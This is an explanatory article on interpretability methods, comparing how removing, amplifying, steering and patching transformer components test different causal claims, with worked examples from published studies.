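# Why amplifying a model component tests different claims than removing it

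## What it means to remove or amplify part of a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its output. Developers design the training process, but training itself produces the network's internal workings, so researchers have to find out afterwards what each part does. Much of this work is experimental. A researcher guesses what a part of the network does, such as carrying names to the end of the sentence or making the model refuse dangerous requests, then changes that part while the network runs and looks at what happens to the output.

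Researchers usually change part of a model by removing or amplifying it. Removal, or ablation, takes away the part's contribution, while amplification increases it. Researchers have long used the two together. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes an early team that found neurons that produced trees or windows in an image generator's output, and checked the finding by switching those neurons off and on.

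### The parts

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one, called the residual stream, which has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as a running sum. It starts as an encoding of the token itself, and each layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the network turns the final token's vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and converts the logits into probabilities. In the prompt "Rome is in", the residual stream at "in" starts out encoding little more than the word "in", but by the last layer it must contain enough information about Rome for the model to score "Italy"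 above "France". Because the stream is a sum, it makes sense to ask what would happen if one term were missing or doubled.

Some of those terms come from attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head gives each earlier token a weight, takes a weighted sum of what it reads at those tokens, and adds the result to the stream at the current token. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its own output. The standard example is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) uses this sentence to study heads that carry a name forward to the last token, and one head that lowers the score of the name that appears twice.

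Other terms come from neurons, which sit in the feed-forward block (the MLP) that follows attention in each layer. A neuron's activation is a single number, and the neuron contributes that number times a fixed vector. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons behind particular facts in BERT, an older model that fills in blanks. They found two for the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital. The pair's average activation was 6.36 on a sentence that called Dublin the capital and largest city of Ireland, and −0.30 on one about enjoying Dublin in "Ireland's famed city".

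Single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), so many researchers work with directions instead. A direction is a vector r, usually scaled to length 1, that mixes many entries of the residual stream. The dot product h·r (multiply the two vectors entry by entry, then add up) measures how far the stream h points along r. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built a refusal direction by subtracting the stream's average over 32 harmless prompts from its average over 32 prompts that a model should refuse.

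Unlike that recipe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need a concept chosen in advance. It is a second, separately trained network that approximates the stream x as a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of learned directions, x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, with a training penalty that keeps most of the weights at zero. Each learned direction dᵢ, with its weight fᵢ, is a latent (many papers call it a feature). In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such networks on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The largest had about 34 million latents, and in all three fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One latent in the largest network is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it.

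"Component" will do as a word for any of these: a head, a neuron, a direction or a latent.

### Editing a run

An intervention is an edit made while the model runs. The researcher feeds in a prompt, lets the computation reach the chosen component, overwrites its activation, and lets all later layers proceed from the altered value. The model's weights stay as they were. The result only means something next to the unedited run on the same prompt, and Mueller and colleagues write the comparison as

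effect = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)),

where x is the prompt, z the component, z₁ its natural value, z₂ the value that the researcher puts there, and m some measure of the output. With this sign, a positive effect means that the edit lowered m. Dahiya and Blondin subtract the other way round, so it pays to check before comparing numbers between papers.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most as a choice of m. In the example above, this is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Components add to the stream, and logits are close to a linear function of the stream, so a component contributes a fairly stable number of logits. Probabilities are much less stable, because the same two extra logits can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

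### Four ways to remove

Ablation replaces a component's activation on a given prompt, a, with another value. Zero ablation uses 0. Mean ablation uses ā, the component's average over some set of inputs. Resample ablation uses a(x′), its value on some other input x′. Zero is the simplest choice and the hardest to justify, since the component's usual value may be far from 0. Mean ablation keeps the component's average output and removes whatever was specific to the prompt. Dahiya and Blondin, for instance, replaced each head's output at the last token with its average over many prompts in which no name repeats. Copying the output from a single other sentence might have brought in that sentence's name as well. The three methods can lead to different conclusions about the same component because each substitutes a different value. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) gives a formula that places all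 three on one scale.

For a direction the usual method is projection:

h → h − (h·r)r, with r of length 1.

If h is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), projecting r out of h gives (0, 4), which removes the part of h along r and leaves the rest unchanged. Joad and colleagues do this at every layer but add the same direction at only one, so even within a single paper, removal and amplification can edit quite different numbers of layers. Projection also has no adjustable strength, and the model may not be able to use the vector that remains. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports that one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense after projection.

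### Three ways to amplify

The first is to multiply the component's own output, a → αa. With α = 2, a head writes the same vector at twice the length. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) point out in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* that this edit can strengthen, weaken or reverse what is already there, but cannot turn it in any other direction. With one edit per layer and token, a 19-token prompt in the 48-layer GPT2-XL requires 912 multipliers, while adding a freely chosen vector at each of the same places would require 1,459,200 numbers. On their two simple tasks, the multipliers steered the answer about as well as the added vectors.

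The second, called steering, is to add a multiple of a fixed direction to the stream, h → h + αv. The vector v sets which way the stream moves and α sets how far. Both are typically the same for every input.

The third is clamping, which fixes the activation at a chosen value c whatever the input: a → c. To clamp a latent, Templeton and colleagues split the stream into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the leftover error, change the one latent inside the reconstruction, and add the error back unchanged. They do this at every token. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times the highest value they had recorded for it, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a public version of the experiment that ran for 24 hours, answered a question about how to spend $10 with a suggestion to drive across the bridge and pay the toll. (Much larger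 values, around a hundred times the maximum, typically produce gibberish.)

When the component is silent, meaning that its activation on the prompt is 0, multiplying has no effect, but adding and clamping write a signal that the model had not produced. The table shows what each edit does to one component on a prompt where its activation is 4 and on a prompt where it is silent. The numbers are made up, with a mean activation of 1 and an activation of 3 on the other input.

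| Edit | Active: starts at 4 | Silent: starts at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | 1 | 1 |
| Resample ablation | 3 | 3 |
| Multiply by 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Add 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Clamp at 10 | 10 | 10 |

The right-hand column matters most for sparse-autoencoder latents, because nearly all of them are silent on any given token. The bridge result came from prompts unrelated to bridges, where the latent contributed nothing before the edit. The result is therefore evidence about how later layers respond when the signal is present, rather than about what the latent normally does on those prompts. Although mean ablation and resample ablation are meant to remove a component's contribution, they increase the activation of a silent component.

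### Patching

Patching copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda explain it with two landmarks. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. Then run it on "The Colosseum is in", and when the computation reaches, say, the output of the MLP in layer 10, overwrite that output with the saved one:

a(Colosseum run) ← a(Louvre run).

The rest of the computation then runs normally. If the logit of "Paris" rises relative to that of "Rome", the patched output contained information about which landmark it was or where that landmark is. Repeating the procedure at each layer shows which layers' outputs contain that information.

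The choice of the two prompts determines what the experiment can detect. Both are in English and state a location, so the patch preserves that information, whereas zeroing the same output would have destroyed it along with the landmark. If the first prompt were "Il Colosseo è dentro" instead, the landmark would stay the same and the patch would show where the model represents the language. Resample ablation is also a patch, but with a less carefully chosen pair of prompts. One can also copy in the opposite direction, from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run, but Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two directions are not symmetric.

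### One scale from reversal to amplification

Unlike the other edits, multiplying a component's output by α can either remove or amplify the component. Setting α = 0 removes it (zero ablation), and α = 1 leaves it unchanged. Values between 0 and 1 weaken it, values above 1 strengthen it, and negative values reverse the sign of its output. Not all papers use this scale. Stoehr and colleagues multiply by 1 + βα, so α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) uses both conventions, αh for single neurons and x + αx_S for a group of directions, where x_S is the part of x along those directions, measured from its mean. In the second formula, α = −1 removes that part by setting it to its mean, and α = 1 doubles its distance from the mean.

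Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of "Italy" relative to "France". Counting only this direct contribution, setting α = 0 lowers the logit difference by 2, α = 2 raises it by 2, and α = −1 lowers it by 4. Removing the head and doubling its output therefore have equal and opposite direct effects. The total effects also depend on every later layer, since each computes a new output from the edited stream.

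Early results looked symmetric. Dai and colleagues matched about four neurons in BERT to each fact. On average, setting those neurons to 0 lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03%, and doubling them raised it by 31.17%. The fall is less informative than the rise because they had selected the neurons using a score that adds up the change in the answer's probability as one neuron goes from 0 to its natural value, which is the effect of removing it. The score doesn't cover values above the natural one (α = 1), so selecting neurons this way did not guarantee the gain from doubling.

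The comparison group consisted of neurons picked only for their large activations. Setting those neurons to 0 lowered the probability of the correct answer by 1.47% on average, and doubling them lowered it by 1.27%. The effects are tiny, but both are decreases, whereas settings on opposite sides of α = 1 were expected to have opposite effects. These results suggest that amplifying a part doesn't always strengthen a behaviour that removing it weakens.

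## What each experiment predicts, and when the predictions are opposites

To see how removal and doubling can both weaken a behaviour, as they did in Dai and colleagues' comparison group, it helps to treat the behaviour as a function of the multiplier. Let f(α) be the chosen measure of the output (a logit difference, say, or a probability) when a researcher multiplies a component's output by α and lets the rest of the model run. The unedited model gives f(1), removal gives f(0), and doubling gives f(2). Then

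removal effect = f(1) − f(0), the behaviour lost with the component,

doubling effect = f(2) − f(1), the behaviour gained from a second helping of it.

Anyone who treats the experiments as mirror images expects these two numbers to be equal. The gap between them is

[f(2) − f(1)] − [f(1) − f(0)] = f(2) − 2f(1) + f(0),

so the experiments mirror each other only when f(2) − 2f(1) + f(0) = 0. This holds if f is a straight line from 0 to 2. A curve can also satisfy it by luck, if its values at 0, 1 and 2 happen to line up.

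A component's direct contribution to the logits grows roughly in proportion to α, which is some reason to expect its total effect to be linear. But the total effect also passes through later layers, where neurons with a cutoff, attention weights that have to sum to 1, and normalisation steps that rescale the whole vector can all make it nonlinear.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* measures how far the responses of later components depart from a straight line when models judge statements true or false. In each of the four models tested, one or two neurons carried about half of the verdict. The researchers moved those neurons along a scale on which +1 is the unedited value, −1 is the value on the opposite statement, and 0 is the midpoint. They recorded how much each of 81 later components contributed to the verdict. Between +1 and −1, the contributions followed nearly straight lines. Lines fitted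 at three points on the scale predicted the contributions at two others to within a median of 9% of each component's range. Beyond −1, the responses levelled off.

That supports linear predictions about removal, which usually falls within the range where the relationship was linear. It is much weaker evidence about amplification, since none of the settings was above +1. The levelling-off beyond −1 is a reason to expect the relationship to stop being linear above +1 too.

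### Three small examples

Suppose a model is choosing between two answers. The right one leads by a margin of 3 logits, and the component supplies 2 of them. With only two options, the probability of the right answer is 1/(1 + e^(−margin)). Removing the component cuts the margin to 1 and the probability from 0.953 to 0.731. Doubling it raises the margin to 5 and the probability to 0.993. Both change the margin by 2 logits, but removal lowers the probability by 22 percentage points while doubling raises it by only 4, because the probability was already close to its ceiling of 1.

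If the right answer starts 3 logits behind, the two effects swap sizes. Removal lowers its probability from 0.047 to 0.007, a loss of 4 percentage points, while doubling raises it to 0.269, a gain of 22. A researcher who measures probabilities could therefore call the same component important for keeping a behaviour and useless for increasing it, or the reverse, depending on which prompts were in the test set. Accuracy is an even worse measure, because amplification can't improve the score on a question the model already gets right. Researchers can repeat the comparison in logits, and if the asymmetry disappears, it came from the measure.

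**The behaviour needs both parts.** To answer "What is the capital of Italy?", a model has to carry forward both the country and the fact that the question is about a capital. Suppose these signals have strengths A and B, both equal to 1 in the unedited run, and the behaviour is only as strong as the weaker one. If a researcher multiplies A by α, the strength of the behaviour is f(α) = min(α, 1), so f(0) = 0, f(1) = 1 and f(2) = 1. Removing A destroys the behaviour, but doubling A has no effect because B is then the weaker signal. Measuring the behaviour differently wouldn't remove this asymmetry, because it is in the model.

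**Either part is enough.** Suppose two heads, A and B, carry the same name to the last token, and a later layer uses whichever signal is stronger. If we multiply A by a and leave B at 1, the behaviour is f(a) = max(a, 1), so f(0) = 1, f(1) = 1 and f(2) = 2. Removing A changes nothing because B still supplies the full signal, but doubling A doubles the behaviour. Someone who only removed A would discard it, while someone who only doubled it might call it the source of the behaviour.

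In all three examples, the effects of the two experiments differ in size, but doubling never reduces the behaviour. For doubling to reduce it, f must decrease somewhere between 1 and 2. A simple example is a later component that responds when two signals match, such as f = 1 − |A − B|. With B = 1, this gives f(0) = 0, f(1) = 1 and f(2) = 0. Removing A and doubling A reduce the behaviour by the same amount because both spoil the match. Dai and colleagues' comparison neurons have the same pattern, though the reported numbers don't show that matching caused it.

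In large models, an effect can change direction as the intervention gets stronger. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports steering experiments on five traits, with a multiplier for which 0 is the unedited model. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew with the multiplier up to a point, then dropped sharply. For eagerness to use tools, intermediate multipliers made performance worse, and larger ones produced a new, stable and quite different behaviour. A researcher who tested only one strength would have reached a different conclusion depending on which one they chose.

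### Noising and denoising

Many researchers avoid zeros and multipliers altogether and patch between two prompts. They call the prompt that shows the behaviour clean and the prompt that doesn't corrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions:

- Noising runs the model on the clean prompt and inserts the component's value from the corrupted one. If the behaviour breaks, the clean value was "necessary to maintain" it.
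- Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and inserts the value from the clean one. If the behaviour comes back, the clean value was "sufficient to restore" it.

This is still the standard reading, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) repeats it almost word for word. Heimersheim and Nanda show that noising and denoising are different tests, although this reading can make them seem like the same test run forwards and backwards. They use two small circuits, in which components A and B feed a third component, C, that produces the output.

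If C needs both A and B (an AND circuit), noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone does nothing because B still has its corrupted value. A is therefore necessary but not sufficient. If C needs only one of them (an OR circuit), denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising A alone does nothing because B still has its clean value. A is then sufficient but not necessary. A researcher who only noises single components will therefore find C but miss A and B in the OR circuit, and one who only denoises them will miss A and B in the AND circuit.

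The same paper also describes a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". Noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, while denoising identifies only the neuron. The head fails the denoising test because patching it restores "Nobel" but leaves "Peace" corrupted, and the neuron needs both. The neuron passes because its patched value comes from a clean run and so already includes the results of the earlier steps. Successful denoising therefore shows that the information passes through a component, but not that the component computed it.

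Denoising can also appear to succeed when it hasn't. On a corrupted prompt the model usually favours the wrong answer, so an edit that merely damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and raise the logit difference. Suppose the difference is +3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. An edit that erases the model's preference brings it to 0, which counts as restoring half of the behaviour, even though the edit supplied no information about the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking each answer's logit.

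The disagreement between noising and denoising has an exact size. Write Y(component, rest) for the output, where each entry records whether the value comes from the clean prompt (1) or the corrupted one (0). Then

noising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1),

denoising effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0),

and the first minus the second is

interaction = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) − Y(1, 0) + Y(0, 0).

This formula comes from *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026), which took it from the statistics of causal mediation. The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for an AND circuit, 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for an OR circuit, and 0 if the two contributions simply add up. Like the mirror condition, it measures how far the later layers depart from a straight-line function. The mirror condition measures this as one component goes from absent to normal to doubled, while the interaction measures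 it across the component and everything around it. A model can therefore pass one test and fail the other. If the behaviour is the product A × B, for instance, doubling A exactly mirrors removing it, yet A contributes nothing without B.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of prompts. The corrupted prompts used three different names, so none repeated. Denoising L9H9 (layer 9, head 9), which copies names to the output, raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than denoising any other head. Noising it lowered the difference by only 0.294. One possible reason for the small drop is self-repair, in which later heads partly make up for a missing one. Nine heads that help to detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. When heads were ranked by the effect of noising them, all nine were among the 26 most important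 of the model's 144 heads, but only one was when they were ranked by denoising. A signal that a name has repeated has little effect by itself if the heads that use it lack the other inputs they need.

How closely noising and denoising agree depends heavily on the prompts. When the corrupted prompt swapped the names, the two methods ranked the heads of GPT-2 small very similarly (a rank correlation of 0.919, where 1 is perfect agreement). With three different names, the correlation fell to 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium to 0.15. Two papers can therefore disagree about how important the same head is on the same task because they used different corrupted prompts, even if neither made a mistake.

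A component's effect can even change sign depending on the state of the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all the heads outside the known 26-head circuit with values from the corrupted prompt. This lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already knocked out. The heads therefore helped in the first case but not in the second, which no single number could express.

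Experiments that change one component at a time cannot reveal such interactions, because they never reach the state in which two components have changed. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show that if one component feeds another through a linear connection, a researcher can add a whole family of interaction terms to the explanation without changing its prediction for any single patch, because the terms are zero in every state that a single patch can reach. In real models, single patches never missed the interaction completely. But in 171 of 185 runs on three models, the interaction identified from the connection was over ten times more visible, in mean square, when the researchers patched both components together.

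Kadu and colleagues then ran the missing combinations on one well-known link in GPT-2 small, from a head that marks the repeated name to a head that copies the other one. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of only 2.62%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the large interaction for L9H9, because the experiments differ. Kadu and colleagues changed one earlier head and held the copying head's output at chosen values, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues changed everything else in the run at once. A head's effect could depend little on one earlier head and still depend on the rest of the model's combined activity. Kadu and colleagues call their result exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

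### AND, OR and ADDER gates

If noising misses OR circuits and denoising misses AND circuits, it makes sense to run both. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses both to sort edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. The method searches for important edges once by noising and once by denoising, keeping about the same number each time. Edges that only noising finds belong to AND gates, and edges that only denoising finds belong to OR gates. Edges that both find belong to what the paper calls ADDER gates, where each input contributes its own share.

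The labels on GPT-2 small were checked by removing one or two edges into the same component and measuring how much of that component's effect on the output was left. The measure is KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

| Gate | Both edges kept | One edge removed | Both edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0.00 |
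| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0.00 |

The results in the middle column partly follow from the labeling, since edges were labeled OR for having little effect when noised alone. Comparing them with the last column is more informative. For an OR gate, almost the whole effect survives the loss of one edge but disappears when the second is lost too, so the edges are substitutes. This seems to be because the OR gates mostly joined heads that do the same job, while the AND gates joined heads that do different jobs.

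If a search misses the substitutes, the model can still get some answers right after the edges it found are deleted. Using one fast search method, Chen and colleagues found 5,000 edges for the Mary-and-John task by noising alone. After they deleted those edges, the model still got 29% of the answers right. When they chose the same number of edges by noising and denoising together, accuracy after deletion fell to 9%. Denoising alone lowered it to 13%, so most of the improvement came from adding denoising, which researchers usually skip. The extra search at most doubles the computation.

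The sorting mislabels ADDER edges if one search keeps many more edges than the other. It also has no category for components that interact in other ways, such as the matching circuit above, and Chen and colleagues note that it would miss XOR gates (one or the other, but not both). Vaidyanathan and colleagues' findings are another reason for caution. Several of the backup name-copying heads in GPT-2 have the negative interaction that an OR gate would produce, which suggests that they stand in for the main copying heads. But for three of them, knocking out the main copying heads left the backup heads' effect about the same.

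A more basic problem for amplification is that all these gates only describe what happens when an input is on or off, which fixes f(0) and f(1) but not f(2). Chen and colleagues built their toy gates with the function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Their AND gate is ReLU(A + B − 1) and their OR gate is 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B). For inputs of 0 and 1, these give the same outputs as min(A, B) and max(A, B). When A is doubled from 1 to 2, the outputs differ, as the table shows for B = 1.

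| How A and B combine | f(0) | f(1) | f(2) | Removal effect | Doubling effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, A + B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| AND, as min(A, B) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND, as ReLU(A + B − 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| OR, as max(A, B) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| OR, as 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Match, 1 minus the gap between A and B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Three rows have f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, but their doubling effects are 0, 1 and −1. So establishing an AND gate by switching inputs on and off, however carefully, doesn't determine what amplification will do. That can only be found by amplifying the component and measuring the effect.

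### Why denoising is not amplification

In terms of the multiplier, denoising is closer to removal in reverse than to amplification, even though it adds something to a run that lacked it. Noising replaces the component's normal value with an uninformative one in an otherwise clean run, while denoising restores the normal value in an otherwise corrupted run. Both use only values that the model produced on some prompt. Doubling goes past the normal value, often to one that no ordinary prompt would produce.

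The two can even push in opposite directions. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, gives an example that needs no curves at all. Take its simplest version, in which a model answers yes if the sum of two components is positive and no if it is negative. On the clean prompt both components are 1, so the sum is 2 and the answer is yes. On the corrupted prompt both are −½, so the sum is −1 and the answer is no. Now edit one component on the corrupted prompt:

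- Copying in its clean value gives 1 − ½ = ½, and the answer flips to yes.
- Removing it gives 0 − ½ = −½, and the answer stays no.
- Doubling it (a case that Khemais doesn't discuss) gives −1 − ½ = −1½, a firmer no.

Here, removal and doubling move the sum by ½ in opposite directions. The patch moves it by 1½ in the same direction as removal. Its effect differs because patching depends on the difference between the component's values on the two prompts, while removal and doubling depend on its value on this one. Khemais proves that in such a model neither quantity limits the other. A component with a large constant output can have a large effect when removed and none when patched, because its value is the same on both prompts.

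Some edits share features of both amplification and denoising. If a latent is inactive on a prompt and a researcher clamps it to a value it often reaches on other prompts, the edit amplifies the latent relative to the unedited run but, like denoising, uses a normal value. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration used values far beyond the normal range, so it doesn't show whether ordinary values would have been enough to change the subject. Researchers can test this by measuring what fraction of a behaviour appears when they install a normal value and what fraction disappears when they remove it.

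### Which claim each experiment tests

Much of the confusion comes from the word "controls". "This direction controls refusal" can mean four different things: that refusal depends on the direction in the prompts under study, that the direction's normal value is enough to produce refusal, that more of it produces more refusal, or that a developer could use it to adjust how much the model refuses. In the max(A, B) example, the behaviour doesn't depend on A, yet more of A gives more behaviour. With min(A, B), the behaviour depends on A, but more of A doesn't increase it.

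Even a clearly successful experiment supports a narrower claim than researchers often want. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. If editing an activation changes how often a model refuses, the result supports the claim that editing at that point changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't establish that the edited activation is the refusal mechanism, or that the edit will work on a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals). If researchers can only predict refusal from the activations, they have shown even less, because something earlier in the model could be causing both the activations and the refusal.

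The claim that a component works as a dial is the most demanding, because it covers a whole range of settings rather than two or three points. In the steering experiments on the 35-billion-parameter model, two of the five traits failed it outright. Turning up the directions for persistence and risk calibration suppressed the model's main habit of asking the user, but no multiplier produced another action in its place. The researchers couldn't have predicted this from how well they could read the trait from the model's activations. A linear readout explained 79.5% of the variation in risk calibration, which they couldn't steer, and 73.7% of the variation in deference, which they could.

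A negative result also supports only a limited conclusion. If removal changes nothing, the behaviour doesn't depend on the component while the rest of the model is intact, but the component may still contribute to it, as either head does in the max(A, B) example. If doubling changes nothing, the behaviour may already be at its maximum or may be limited by another component. The table applies only if the researcher has checked the logits as well as the probabilities and the edited model still writes coherent text.

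| Claim | Experiment that tests it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour depends on the component here | Remove or noise it on prompts that show the behaviour | The behaviour continues at full strength |
| Its normal value is enough | Denoise it: copy its value from a prompt that shows the behaviour into a matched prompt that doesn't | The behaviour stays absent, or only the wrong answer gets weaker |
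| More of it gives more of the behaviour | Raise the multiplier above 1 in small steps, on prompts where the component is active | The behaviour stays level or falls while the measure still has room to rise |
| It can be used as a control knob | Try a range of settings in both directions on new prompts, and compare with equally large edits along random directions | The behaviour jumps, reverses or collapses within the range, moves in different directions on different prompts, or responds just as well to the random edits |

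## How to remove a component and read a small effect

Removing a single component often changes very little. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes an early study that tested the 144 attention heads of BERT and found that most hardly mattered to performance. A small effect may mean that the component does little, that later components made up for its loss, or that the edit helped the output in some unrelated way. Large effects are ambiguous too, because the value that replaces the component's activation can itself do damage.

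### What to put in the component's place

A component always has some activation, so removing it means replacing that activation with another. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways the replacement can hurt performance. Deletion removes information about the prompt, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. Spoofing inserts wrong information. Suppose a head copies "Mary" to the last token, and a researcher replaces its output with its output on a sentence about Alice. This deletes "Mary" but also inserts "Alice". Later layers may now process the prompt as if it were about Alice, or they may receive "Alice" from this head and "Mary" from another, a combination that never occurred in training. Either way, the model does worse for a reason unrelated to how much its performance depends on the head.

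Zero ablation avoids inserting another prompt's content, but it assumes that later layers treat 0 as the absence of a signal. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) mapped the 26-head circuit for the Mary-and-John task in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They point out that later components may depend on a head's average output as a constant. Zeroing gave them noisy results, so they used averages instead.

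An average keeps whatever its prompts have in common. One name repeats in every Mary-and-John prompt, so an average over those prompts would still contain the signal that a name has repeated, which the task depends on. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names. They did this separately for each sentence template, so that a given position always had the same grammatical role. Even a well-chosen average can be a value that the component never takes. If a neuron is always at 0 or 10, its mean of 5 may be as unusual an input to later layers as any other number.

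Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the value it produced on a different prompt, so it carries the most risk of spoofing. The measured effect also varies with the donor prompt, so researchers average over several.

Li and Janson's own method, optimal ablation, searches for the least harmful constant:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x with the component set to a), M(x)),

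where M(x) is the unedited model's prediction on prompt x and L measures how far the edited prediction is from it. The search starts at the mean and proceeds by gradient descent. The reasoning is that no constant contains any information about the particular prompt, so every constant deletes equally much. If one constant does more damage than another, the extra damage must be spoofing. Resampling can't beat the best constant either, because its average damage is an average over many constants, none of which does better than a*.

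Li and Janson compared the methods on every attention head and MLP block in GPT-2 small, using the Mary-and-John task. For the median component, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as the mean. If their reasoning is right, most of the damage that zero ablation measures for a typical component is caused by the zero itself.

The optimal constant can also understate a component's importance. It is fitted to the task, so it can supply whatever the task's prompts have in common. If nearly every answer in the test set were "true", the best constant might push the output towards "true", and removing an important component would look harmless.

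| Replacement | What it assumes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Later layers treat 0 as no signal | The component's usual output may be far from 0 |
| Mean | The average is neutral | It keeps what the averaged prompts share, and may be a value that never occurs |
| Resample | Another prompt's value is uninformative here | It inserts that prompt's content, and the result depends on the donor |
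| Optimal constant | The least harmful constant is closest to absence | It may supply an answer that the task's prompts share |

### How removal pushes the model off-distribution

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, start from a similar division. They suppose that each neuron has a baseline value and departs from it when the input contains something relevant. On this view, fixing the neuron at any constant harms the model's performance by removing that information, and does further harm that grows with the constant's distance from the baseline. They tested several constants by replacing the values of a random half of the neurons in the attention layers of Mistral 7B, an open language model. The unedited model predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time.

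| Replacement value | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|
| Each neuron's most common value | 51% |
| Mean | 50% |
| Zero | 48% |
| Values from random or generated text | 18% to 27% |

Resampling did by far the most damage, even though it used only values the model had produced. A value can be normal for the component and still conflict with the rest of the run. Replacing values with zero worked well here, probably because most of these neurons have values centred on 0, which may not be true of other components. The ranking also changed between models. When the researchers replaced 90% of the neurons in RoBERTa, a model that fills in blanks, values from random tokens gave the lowest error.

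Going off-distribution can also make an effect look too small. Before a transformer converts the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a factor S that grows with the stream's length. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, show how this step can hide a loss. A head that contributes to the right answer often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing it shortens the stream, S falls to a smaller value S′, and everything that remains counts for more. If no other component changes,

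change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect,

where the direct effect is what the head adds to the logit without passing through any later component. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 15, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and removing the head raises S/S′ to 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.30, and the lost head takes away 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51. The logit falls by only 0.21. More than half of the head's contribution seems to have been replaced, although no other component has done anything differently.

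Rushing and Nanda measured S/S′ on the tokens where one head of Pythia-160M, a small open model, contributed most. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens after resampling, 99% after mean ablation and all of them after zero ablation. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the logit of the right answer, even though the head had been supporting that answer. On average, rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, which Rushing and Nanda treat as a rough figure. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or keeping S at its unedited value.

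The same arithmetic applies to amplification. If doubling the head in this example lengthened the stream so that S/S′ became 0.98, the logit would change by −0.02 × 15 + 0.98 × 0.5 = +0.19. Rescaling would offset more than half of the head's contribution in both experiments.

### Self-repair

Rescaling is a passive form of self-repair. Researchers found the more striking forms by accident. Wang and colleagues identified three heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output. To check that they hadn't missed any, they knocked out all three at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads now had the strongest direct effects on the answer, which they called backup name movers. Four closely resembled the original three. The others behaved differently in the unedited model, and one seemed to copy the subject of each clause.

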